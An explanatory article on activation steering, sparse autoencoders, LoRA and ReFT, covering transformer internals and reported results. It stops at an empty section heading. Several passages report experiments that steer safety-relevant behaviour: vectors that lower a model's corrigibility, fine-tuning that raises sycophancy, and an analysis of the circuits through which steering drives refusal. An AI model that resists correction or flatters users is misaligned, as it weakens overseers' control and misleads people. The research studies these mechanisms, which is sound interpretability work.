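# Steering and Adapting Language Models by Editing Their Internal Representations

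## Hidden states, fine-tuning and sparse autoencoders

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its output depends on the prompt and on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. To get from the prompt to a prediction, the model computes many intermediate vectors. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by editing those vectors while the model runs, without changing its weights. Researchers first made such edits to study how models work. More recently, many have proposed them as a way to adapt a general-purpose model to do a particular job or behave in a particular manner without retraining it.

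Steering competes with two existing ways to adapt a model, writing better prompts and training its weights further. Most published comparisons use open models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, because outsiders can edit a model's vectors only if they can download its weights. The largest commercial systems are far bigger, and results from small models may not carry over to them.

### One token's path through the model

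Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses the example sentence "The bar closes at 4". A tokenizer first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then replaces each token with a vector, called its embedding. The length of this vector, called the model's width, ranges from hundreds of numbers in a small model to tens of thousands in a very large one.

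The vector now passes through a stack of layers, 26 in Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B and 96 in GPT-3. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, an activation or a representation. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so the hidden state at any depth is the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but carries whatever one layer passes to a later one.

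Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. At the token "4" in "The bar closes at 4", an attention head computes a weight for each token so far, takes the weighted sum of vectors derived from those tokens' hidden states, and adds a transformed version of the sum to the hidden state at "4". The hidden state at "4" can then contain the information that the number is a closing time. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at "bar" is the same in "The bar closes at 4" as in "The bar is made of metal", because the words that show which kind of bar is meant come later.

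The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers (typically four times as long), applies a nonlinear function such as setting negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the hidden state's original length. People usually call the entries of the longer list the model's neurons.

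After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by one more matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Because the residual stream is a sum, a vector added to the hidden state at layer 10 stays in the input to every later layer unless some layer cancels it. Through attention, an edit at one token can also affect later tokens, but never earlier ones.

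### Prompts, weights and hidden states

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) argues that prompting a model, changing its weights and editing its hidden states all count as ways of adapting it. Prompting needs no training, but results vary with the prompt's phrasing and the order of any examples in it. A change to the weights applies to every later input, whereas an edit to the hidden states lasts only while it is switched on.

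Full fine-tuning is the most direct way to change the weights. A developer collects examples of the desired behaviour, such as questions paired with good answers, and adjusts every weight by gradient descent so that the model gives those answers a higher probability. The result is a second model as large as the first. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that one saved copy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, takes 350 gigabytes, and that training it takes 1.2 terabytes of memory. Training takes more memory because the usual optimizer also keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square.

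Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) avoids most of this burden by training a small number of parameters and keeping the rest frozen. Adapters are small trainable networks placed between the frozen layers. They add few parameters, but they slow the model down because the hardware has to run them one after another. On GPT-2 medium, Hu and colleagues measured a delay of 2 to 3 per cent for 32 long texts processed together, and of 21 to 30 per cent for a single short text, which is closer to what happens when one user waits for a reply. Prompt tuning and prefix tuning instead train vectors that act as a prompt before the text, which leaves less room for the text itself.

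Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, has neither drawback. It leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds to it the product of two thin trained matrices:

W + BA

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8 as typical sizes. At these sizes, A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and together they hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 trained numbers. The full matrix holds 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million, which is 256 times as many. LoRA, too, in effect adds a vector to an activation. A reduces each input vector to 8 numbers, and B turns those into a vector of width 4,096, which is added to the full matrix's ordinary output.

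B starts at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the original. After training, the developer can store the sum W + BA, and the model then runs exactly as fast as before. Subtracting BA restores the old weights. In Hu and colleagues' GPT-3 experiments, with rank 4 and only two of the attention matrices adapted in each layer, the file for one task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The original model plus a hundred of these files would take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

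LoRA scored slightly higher than full fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of English comprehension tests. On RoBERTa-base, LoRA averaged 87.2 with 0.3 million trained parameters, and full fine-tuning averaged 86.4 with 125 million. On the larger DeBERTa XXL, the scores were 91.3 and 91.1. These models are old and tiny by today's standards, but LoRA is still the usual baseline, so a method for efficient adaptation has to be compared with it rather than with full fine-tuning.

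Hu and colleagues had guessed that LoRA would work because the change a model needs for a new task has a low "intrinsic rank", meaning that it involves few independent directions. On GPT-3 a rank of one or two was enough, in matrices whose full rank is 12,288. If adaptation needs so few directions, it might be possible to skip the weights and edit the hidden states along those directions. *ReFT* (2024), which proposes trained edits to hidden states, points out that LoRA cannot do this because the residual stream has no weights to update.

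### Concepts as directions

To edit a hidden state sensibly, one needs some idea of what its numbers represent. Most work in this field assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of hidden states. In the classic example from word embeddings, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to that of "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) states the hypothesis more exactly. If concepts 1, 2, ... have strengths x₁, x₂, ... and directions d₁, d₂, ..., the hidden state is the sum x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + .... The hypothesis concerns only how the strengths combine into the vector, and the model may need a very complicated computation to get those strengths from the text.

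The hypothesis is plausible because layers read the residual stream by multiplying it by matrices, and a matrix can pick out a direction in one step. But it remains contested as a universal claim. Ostermann and colleagues base their case for steering on the weaker claim that approximately linear structure is common and stable enough for edits to work.

A second hypothesis, superposition, is that models store more concepts than they have dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, at most 4,096 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a toy network that was given five concepts but only two dimensions to store them in. When the concepts were often present together, the network stored only the two most important. When each was rarely present, it began to store the others too, which caused some interference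 between concepts.

Five concepts can share a two-dimensional space if their directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. Projecting a vector onto a concept's direction gives the reading for that concept. If one concept is present at strength 1, its two neighbours each show a false reading of 0.31 and the other two show −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negatives to zero leaves only the true concept. But if two non-neighbouring concepts are both present at strength 1, each reads only 0.19, while the absent concept between them reads 0.62. The same clean-up step then erases both real concepts and keeps the absent one, so the scheme works only if concepts rarely occur together. This interference also suggests why steering might have side effects, since pushing a hidden state along one direction changes the readings for its neighbours as well.

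Superposition would also explain why individual neurons are hard to interpret. If concepts lie along directions that involve many neurons, each neuron will help represent many concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one such "polysemantic" neuron in a small language model, which fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

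Superposition is probably not the whole explanation for polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues tried to build models without superposition and still got polysemantic neurons. They illustrate why with a network that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive contexts, each with its own correct next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one context and about 0.7 if it fires for two unrelated contexts, so training favours the neuron that responds to both. The residual stream has no natural set of neurons to inspect, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the surrounding matrices to match, and have a model that behaves identically with completely different numbers in every position.

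### Sparse autoencoders

What one would like, then, is a method for finding the meaningful directions without knowing them in advance. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the main attempt at one. It is a small separate network that researchers train to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define it with two equations, for a hidden state x:

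f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It turns x into a much longer list f, with one number for each dictionary entry, and the function σ sets most of those numbers to zero. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each surviving number by that entry's direction and adds the results up to give x̂, a reconstruction of x. An entry in the dictionary is a feature. It has an activation on each token, which is its number in f, and a decoder direction, which is its column in W_dec. (Lieberum and colleagues write "latent" for the dictionary entry, so as not to suggest that every entry matches a concept the model really uses. Most other authors say "feature".)

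Training minimises the sum of two terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the hidden state and its rewritten version. The second is the sparsity penalty, the number of active features multiplied by a constant λ. A larger λ leads to fewer active features but worse reconstructions. The formula doesn't measure whether the features are meaningful. The hope is that if a hidden state really is a sum of a few concepts, the autoencoder will minimize the two terms by finding those concepts.

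For σ, the Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold, learned in training. It outputs zero below the threshold and leaves values above it unchanged. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) illustrates why the jump helps with a toy case. When a feature is absent, interference from other features produces readings centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. When it is present, the readings centre on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. An ordinary ReLU, which zeroes only negative numbers, lets half of the noise through. Subtracting 1 from every reading before applying the ReLU blocks about 84 per cent of the noise, but also reduces a true 2 to 1. A jump at 1 blocks the same share of the noise and keeps the 2 unchanged.

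Training SAEs takes a lot of computing. Gemma Scope covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B model, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million features. Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text, and training the whole set took over a fifth of the computing used to train GPT-3. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for the newer Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Anyone can download both sets, which is why so many steering experiments use Gemma.

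SAEs reconstruct hidden states imperfectly. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model of undisclosed size. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and these accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the hidden states, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. In the largest SAE, 65 per cent of the features were dead, meaning that they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens.

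Lieberum and colleagues tested how much such errors matter by replacing the real hidden state with its reconstruction in the running model and measuring how much worse the next-token predictions became. Predictions worsened more for replacements in the residual stream than for those at the outputs of attention or MLP blocks, presumably because every later layer depends on the stream. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that a certified gap in the faithfulness of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B widens with depth, although its bounds are loose for JumpReLU.

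There is also no single correct dictionary. A feature in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, and even a large dictionary can miss concepts.

### How features get their labels

An SAE produces features that are numbered but unnamed. To name a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most and have a language model briefly describe what they have in common. Google DeepMind (2025) shows a feature labelled "Online scams and fraudulent emails", with "Nigerian Prince" and "defrauding" among the words that activate it.

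A common way to check a feature's label is to give the label to a language model, without the feature's real activations, and have the model predict how active the feature will be on each token of some text. A label scores higher the more closely these predictions correlate with the true values. Lieberum and colleagues report both these scores and human ratings, and JumpReLU did about as well as two other SAE designs on both measures. Templeton and colleagues had a model grade roughly a thousand activating passages for each of four features with straightforward meanings. For a Golden Gate Bridge feature, the strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, while the weaker ones included other bridges and tourist sights.

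A feature's label often fits less well when the feature is only weakly active. Bricken and colleagues examined a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of their training text. Of all the tokens that activated the feature, 81 per cent were in Arabic script, but the share ranged from 25 per cent where the feature was barely active to 98 per cent where it was strongly active. Jørgensen and Hansen label features using forum posts that users have already tagged, with "baseball" for example, instead of asking a language model for descriptions. They look for the features whose activity best matches each tag.

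All of these methods label a feature by the text that activates it. Someone editing a model also needs to know what adding the feature's decoder direction to the hidden state will do, which the label doesn't establish. Bricken and colleagues want people to be able to describe both when a feature is active and how changing it affects later computation, and they want the two descriptions to agree. The standard training described above doesn't guarantee this agreement because it uses only the hidden states and ignores the model's output. For a few of the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, McDougall and colleagues added a short final training phase that also penalises reconstructions for changing the model's predictions.

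Features could still be useful for adaptation. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B worked almost as well on the version fine-tuned to follow instructions. They speculate that fine-tuning mostly changes the weight given to features the base model already has, and adds a few new ones. If so, a developer who knew which features mattered might adjust them directly, with far less training.

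This raises two questions. Can engineers use knowledge of a model's representations to adapt it with fewer resources than LoRA or a good prompt requires? And if they express an edit in disentangled features, each standing for one recognisable thing, is the edit easier for other people to understand and check?

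## The case for fixed steering vectors

The simplest way to steer a model involves no training. A developer runs the model on some examples of a behaviour and some counterexamples, subtracts the average hidden state of the second group from that of the first, and adds the difference, the steering vector, to the model's hidden states from then on. The vector is fixed in that it stays the same whatever the user types. Proponents of this method think it is often enough.

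The idea dates from 2023 and is still widely used. *Selective Steering* (2026) calls difference in means the most established way to build a steering vector. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) uses it as the simpler and better-supported choice.

### Difference in means, step by step

The first step is to collect contrasting examples. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) used multiple-choice questions with two answers. One question, which tests for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The positive example is the question followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the negative example is the same text with the other letter. Because the two texts differ only in that letter, subtracting one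 hidden state from the other should largely cancel what they share, such as topic, phrasing and format. The difference also reflects the letters themselves, so if the positive answer were always A, the vector would partly represent the letter A.

For behaviours that don't come with neatly paired examples, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common fallback of subtracting the average activation over the whole dataset from the average over the examples that show the behaviour.

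The developer then runs the model on every example, records the hidden state h at a chosen layer and token, and computes

v = (mean of h over positive examples) − (mean of h over negative examples)

When the model is in use, the program replaces each hidden state h at that layer with

h + αv

where α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes away from the behaviour.

Suppose hidden states had only three components, and the positive examples averaged (2, 1, 0) and the negative ones (0, 1, 0). Subtracting the negative average from the positive one gives (2, 0, 0). The middle component cancels because it is 1 in both averages. Dividing by the vector's length, 2, gives the unit direction (1, 0, 0). At a strength of 4, the program adds (4, 0, 0) to the hidden state.

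Suppose the model's final matrix gives the token "yes" a weight of 0.5 on the first component. The score for "yes", called its logit, rises by 4 × 0.5 = 2. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so if the other tokens' logits stay the same, the odds of "yes" grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If "yes" had a 10 per cent chance before the edit, it now has a 45 per cent chance. Doubling the strength to 8 would multiply the original odds by about 55 and raise the chance to 86 per cent, so modest changes in strength can have large effects. In a real model, the edit also passes through many nonlinear layers before it reaches the final matrix, so nobody can work out its effect by hand like this.

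The example also shows why strengths in different papers are hard to compare. A strength of 4 on the unit direction is the same edit as a strength of 2 on the raw difference.

### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the strength

Panickssery and colleagues tested steering at every layer of two Llama 2 chat models. It worked best around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Examples of a behaviour and of its opposite began to form separate clusters about a third of the way through the layers. When the researchers added the vector from layer 13 at other layers, its effect dropped steeply around layer 17, perhaps because the model had already used the information by then.

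Researchers must choose which tokens to read the hidden states from and which to add the vector to. With multiple-choice examples, the natural place to read is the answer letter. Free text has no equally obvious place, so researchers have used the average over the whole response, its last token, or the last token before the response begins. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every position after the user's prompt.

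Trying all the combinations takes time. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, considered 22 layers and five strengths, which makes 110 test runs for each behaviour. They looked for a shortcut in a number called d′, which measures how cleanly the training examples separate along the steering direction:

d′ = (distance between the two group means) ÷ (typical spread within a group)

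If the toy examples above had a standard deviation of 0.5 along the first axis in both groups, d′ would be 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4. Computing d′ takes no extra runs of the model because it uses the hidden states already collected to build the vector. Testing only the three layers with the highest d′ took 15 runs and recovered a median of 97 per cent of the improvement that the full search found on multiple-choice questions. With free-text answers, the median was 90 to 100 per cent, depending on which tokens supplied the hidden states. The tests covered five behaviours in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. The shortcut did worst on hallucination in Gemma 2 9B, where it reached 76 per cent accuracy, compared with 96 per cent for the full search.

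*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) casts more doubt on such measures. In its experiments, steering improved as the number of examples grew, even though the raw gap between positive and negative examples shrank. This may be compatible with the results of Hundia and colleagues, since d′ divides the gap by the spread and they use it mainly to rank layers for a single behaviour. The 2025 study also found that vectors from few examples worked best at low strengths, while vectors from more examples kept improving as the strength increased.

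### From one pair to hundreds

Earlier researchers had found steering vectors by running gradient descent separately for each one. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed them by subtraction instead. Their method, activation addition, takes a pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pads them to the same number of tokens. It then runs the model on both, subtracts one prompt's hidden states from the other's at each position, and adds the result to the hidden states near the start of the user's prompt.

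In GPT-2-XL, a model of 1.5 billion parameters, a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of completions that turned to weddings from about 2 per cent to more than 90 per cent. The effect was weaker on the other topics the researchers tried. At a strength of 2, relevance rose by 5 to 20 per cent for most of them, and "art" fell short of that range. The researchers also tried various prompt pairs before choosing the ones they showcased.

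Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, independently developed a similar method to make models more truthful. They used many labelled answers where Turner and colleagues had used one pair, and they edited the outputs of individual attention heads rather than the whole residual stream. They used training only to choose which heads to edit, fitting a small linear classifier, or probe, to each head's output to tell true answers from false ones. The best probe was right 83.3 per cent of the time, while many did no better than chance. They chose the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted each one's output in the direction from its average for false answers to its average for true ones.

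The test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The edit raised the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA 7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. The score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, because a model could be truthful by answering "I have no comment" to everything, and that answer became more common as the strength of the edit rose. The directions came from other questions in the same benchmark, so the result is less general than it looks. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the same edit raised LLaMA 7B's accuracy from 46.6 to 51.3 per cent.

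Later that year Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, proposed a broader programme of reading and controlling the concepts inside a model. Their procedure for finding a direction, linear artificial tomography, borrows its name from brain scanning and has three steps:

1. Put each of a set of texts into a template that makes the model consider the concept, such as "The amount of <concept> is".
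2. Record the hidden state at the last token, where the model is about to answer.
3. Pair up the recordings, subtract, and find the direction along which the differences vary most, using principal component analysis (PCA).

The main change is that the texts need no labels. Between 5 and 128 texts are usually enough, although a few labelled examples help to choose the layer and the sign of the direction. Adding the resulting vector to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model raised its accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA from 35.9 to 42.4 per cent, compared with 38.8 per cent for a variant of activation addition.

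Panickssery and colleagues then returned to labelled pairs and plain averaging. Their method, contrastive activation addition, replaces the single pair used in activation addition with a large set of the one-letter pairs described above, to average out the quirks of any one prompt. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the corrigible answer rose from 0.57 to 0.83 at a strength of +1 and fell to 0.45 at −1. The score for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, instead fell slightly in both directions, from 0.63 to 0.60 at +1 and to 0.56 at −1.

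More recent work automates collecting the examples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, for which the developer supplies only a plain-language description of a character trait. The final step is still to take a difference in means.

### Why averaging works better than classification

It may seem odd that such a crude calculation has held up against PCA and trained classifiers. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, offer a mathematical reason. Let d be the difference between the positive and negative hidden states in a pair. A good steering vector v should carry each negative state close to its positive partner, so one can look for the v that minimises the average of

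‖d − v‖²

The error is smallest when v is the average of d, which is the difference in means. The remaining error, which no fixed vector can remove, is the variance of d, or how much the required shift varies from pair to pair.

The theorem doesn't guarantee the best behaviour, because it concerns distances between hidden states, and the model's output might depend heavily on some directions and hardly at all on others. In Im and Li's experiments on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, however, difference in means also gave the highest accuracy on all seven behaviours they tested. For corrigibility it reached 90 per cent, against 82 for a classifier's direction and 68 for PCA on the differences. Zou and colleagues' PCA procedure reverses the sign of every other difference so that the shift common to the pairs becomes the main source of variation. Im and Li's formula omits this step, so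 the comparison with PCA may be unfair.

The result against classifiers is better supported, because two other groups found the same thing. Li and colleagues tested both kinds of direction on LLaMA 7B. The unedited model scored 30.5 per cent on TruthfulQA. Shifting its activations along the probes' directions raised the score to 34.8 per cent, and shifting them along the difference between the two groups' means raised it to 42.3. Zou and colleagues looked for a direction representing utility, or how pleasant a described situation is. Logistic regression, a standard classifier, was the most accurate at telling good situations from bad, but adding its direction barely changed what the model wrote. Training a classifier finds whatever best separates two groups, and the model may make little use of that when it writes.

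### What the vector does inside the network

An attention head uses vectors called queries and keys to compute weights, then uses those weights to sum vectors called values. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) points out that an edit to the residual stream alters queries, keys, values and MLP outputs together. We therefore can't tell from the edit alone which of them changes the model's behaviour.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, investigated this for refusal, in which a chat model declines certain requests, in three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They compared steered and unsteered runs on identical text and estimated how much of the difference in predictions passed through each connection between the model's components. They then kept the steered values of the most important connections, a subset called a circuit, and reset all the others to their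 unsteered values. A circuit with about a tenth of the connections was enough to preserve 85 per cent of the effect.

For the two smaller models, they also trained two steering vectors by gradient descent, one to make the desired responses more probable and the other to favour them over undesired ones. These vectors and the difference in means pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42 (identical directions would score 1 and perpendicular ones 0). But their circuits overlapped by roughly 90 per cent or more, and a circuit found with one vector preserved most of the effect of another. A random set of connections twice as large preserved less than 10 per cent of the effect.

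This suggests that, at least for refusal, gradient training finds no pathway through the network that the difference in means does not also use. The evidence is a little weaker than the overlap implies, because all three vectors acted at the same layer and some of the text used to train the other two came from a model steered with the difference in means.

Cheng and colleagues next froze parts of the network in their unsteered state. Freezing all the attention weights, which fix where each head attends, reduced the effect of steering by only 8.83 per cent on average. Freezing the value vectors reduced it by 64 per cent. The vector thus mostly changes what the heads copy and barely changes where they attend. Keeping the vector out of the MLPs' input reduced the effect by about 45 per cent, but the study did not examine what the MLPs do with it.

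To see how steering acts through the value path, suppose a head gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to two tokens, and steering has added the same vector v to both. The head's weighted sum then contains an extra 0.7v + 0.3v = v. Because attention weights always add up to 1, the extra term is v however the head divides its attention. The head multiplies this term by its own matrices and adds the product to the residual stream. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) derives this result for a simplified model without the rescaling step that precedes attention. Cheng and colleagues include that step and find that the input affects the size of the extra term but not its direction.

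The term's direction is constant, so one can compare it with the model's vocabulary to see which tokens it promotes. For some heads in Gemma 2 2B, the top tokens included "prohibition" and "forbidding". This held even for a trained vector that matched only unrelated fragments when compared with the vocabulary directly. The researchers selected these words from each head's top 20 tokens, and the full lists are less tidy.

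Most of a steering vector's components are dispensable. Cheng and colleagues set the least influential ones to zero and kept most of the effect after removing about 85 per cent of all components in Gemma 2 2B, 88 per cent in Qwen 3 8B and 96 per cent in Llama 3.2 3B. In the Llama model, that leaves about 120 of the 3,072 components.

The study tested only refusal, so it is unclear how far this account extends to other behaviours. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* examined vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning. One worked equally well when added after a layer's attention step, so it did not depend on attention in that layer. Another, added at the last layer, acted largely by making one token more likely at the start of the answer. Starting the answer with that token, without the vector, reproduced a substantial part of the gain in accuracy.

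### Why use a fixed vector?

The most obvious reason to use fixed steering vectors is that making them takes little data and computing power. Li and colleagues needed as few as 40 examples to find their heads and directions. Panickssery and colleagues could make a vector for a 7-billion-parameter model in under five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. The time saved is modest, and the comparison leaves out the search for a good layer and strength. Saving memory matters more. Making a vector requires only forward passes, which are ordinary runs of the model and don't need the extra memory that training takes, so any machine that can run the model can also make vectors for it.

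The edit is also easy to undo or change. A developer can switch the vector off, reverse its sign or swap it for another between requests. The developer can also make the edit permanent. Li and colleagues note that their edit adds a constant vector at each layer, so a developer can store it in the model's bias terms, where it adds almost no computation.

A developer can also adjust a vector's strength by any amount, whereas a word is either in a prompt or not, as Turner and colleagues observe. Large strengths degrade the text, however, which limits the usable range. Developers can also combine vectors with prompts. In Panickssery and colleagues' experiments with a 13-billion-parameter model, a system prompt asking for corrigible behaviour raised the corrigibility score from 0.57 to 0.79, and adding the vector raised it to 0.93.

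The most ambitious argument is that steering lets developers use the model's own concepts. A model learns many internal distinctions during training, and a developer may want a change that is simple in those terms but hard to express in a prompt or a set of training examples. Turner and colleagues imagine a model trained on the writing of eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. They speculate that there may be no prompt that gets it to write eloquent mathematics, since none of its training text was both eloquent and mathematical, but that a vector might activate the two abilities together.

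Panickssery and colleagues found similar evidence. They fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions to make it more sycophantic, then asked it open-ended questions and had GPT-4 rate its sycophancy on a ten-point scale. The score fell from 0.58 to 0.00, whereas a steering vector made from the same kind of questions raised it to 1.26. They suggest that steering generalised better because it used a representation the model already had. But all the scores are very low, and they did not optimise the fine-tuning settings.

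A sceptic can reply that developers who know what behaviour they want should train for it directly, since hand-made adjustments to neural networks have usually done worse than more data and better training. Turner and colleagues concede that fine-tuning is more flexible, and they doubt that activation addition could teach a model a new skill.

Zou and colleagues point out another drawback: a fixed vector pushes every input in the same direction. They instead computed a new vector for each question by running the model on it twice, once with an instruction to be truthful and once with an instruction to be untruthful. This raised the 13-billion-parameter model's TruthfulQA score to 54.0 per cent, compared with 42.4 for the fixed vector, but each answer took more than three times as much computing.

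## The case for learned edits to hidden states

A researcher who builds a steering vector by subtraction doesn't see how it affects the model's output until the vector is finished. After that, the researcher can adjust only where the vector is applied (the layer and tokens) and how strongly. Other researchers train the edit, much as fine-tuning trains weights. They choose a formula for the edit and adjust its parameters by gradient descent to improve the model's answers, while keeping the model's own weights frozen. The formula can also depend on the current hidden state, so that different inputs get different edits.

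### Swapping part of a hidden state

This approach grew out of experiments on how models work. In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the model on one text but replaces a hidden state with the value it has when the model reads another text. Suppose the model reads "Paris is a city in", and the researcher overwrites the hidden state at "Paris" with the one at "Rome" in "Rome is a city in". If the model now continues with "Italy", that hidden state carried the information about the country.

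Overwriting the whole vector also brings across everything else the model has computed about Rome. A distributed interchange intervention swaps only the part of the vector that lies in a chosen subspace:

h + Rᵀ(Rs − Rh)

Here h is the hidden state in the current run and s is the one from the other text, each with d numbers. R is a matrix with r rows and d columns, whose rows are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. Rh gives r coordinates of h, one per row, and Rs gives the same coordinates of s. The transpose Rᵀ converts the difference Rs − Rh back into a vector of d numbers. The edited state has the coordinates of s along the rows of R and is otherwise identical to h.

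Take d = 3, r = 1 and R = (0.6, 0.8, 0). If h is (1, 2, 5) and s is (3, 4, 0), then Rh is 2.2 and Rs is 5. The edit adds 2.8 times the row of R, which gives (2.68, 4.24, 5). The coordinate along R is now 5, as in s, and the third component hasn't changed.

Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains R to maximise the probability of the output that the swap should produce, such as "Italy" in the example above. The method thus already trains an edit to a hidden state, though its purpose is to locate a concept.

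### Replacing the swapped value with a learned one

Someone adapting a model has no second text to copy from. *ReFT* therefore replaces the copied coordinates Rs with coordinates computed from h itself:

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

W is a matrix of the same shape as R, and b is a list of r numbers. The edit changes the hidden state's coordinates from Rh to Wh + b. Training adjusts R, W and b to make the correct answers in the training data more probable. This method is called low-rank linear subspace ReFT, or LoReFT.

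Suppose training had produced W = (0, 0, 1) and b = −1 in the small example. For h = (1, 2, 5), the target is 5 − 1 = 4, so the edit raises the coordinate along R from 2.2 to 4. If the third component of h were 2, the target would be 1 and the edit would lower the coordinate, whereas a fixed steering vector would change it by the same amount in both cases.

A simpler variant, DiReFT, drops the subtraction and no longer requires perpendicular rows:

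h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

DiReFT is close to LoRA, with W₁ in place of A and W₂ᵀ in place of B, but it adds its result directly to the residual stream and only at selected tokens. In the ReFT experiments, LoReFT and DiReFT both edit a few tokens at the beginning and end of the prompt and none in the answer, so the edits reach the answer's tokens only through attention.

The researchers also tested which parts of the formula matter. They trained several versions on arithmetic word problems, with these average accuracies in per cent:

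| Edit | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| h + Rᵀb (a trained fixed vector) | 31.3 | 39.5 |
| h + Rᵀ(b − Rh) (coordinates set to constants) | 37.1 | 47.4 |
| h + Rᵀ(Wh + b) (no subtraction) | 42.9 | 49.3 |
| DiReFT | 40.6 | 48.0 |
| LoReFT | 42.6 | 49.6 |

Letting the target depend on the input through W helps considerably, especially in the smaller model. The subtraction inherited from interchange interventions makes no clear difference once W is included, since scores vary by about half a point between runs. The two versions without W have half as many trained parameters and used settings chosen for LoReFT, so the table may understate how well they can perform.

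### How small the edits are

LLaMA 7B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. With a rank of 8 and one edit per layer, LoReFT trains

32 × (2 × 8 × 4,096 + 8) = 2,097,408

parameters, or 0.031 per cent of the model. Siddika, Hossen and colleagues (2025), in *FedReFT*, list nearly the same share, 0.03114 per cent, for Llama 2 7B.

*ReFT* claims to use 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA. The saving comes from the size of its LoRA baseline, which trained 0.826 per cent of LLaMA 7B, or about 56 million parameters. A rank-8 LoRA on one square matrix of that model's width trains 65,536 parameters, almost the same as the 65,544 for a rank-8 LoReFT at one layer. *LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) compared ReFT, with 2.10 million parameters on Llama 2 7B, to a LoRA with 4.19 million, only twice as many.

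### The 2024 results and later retests

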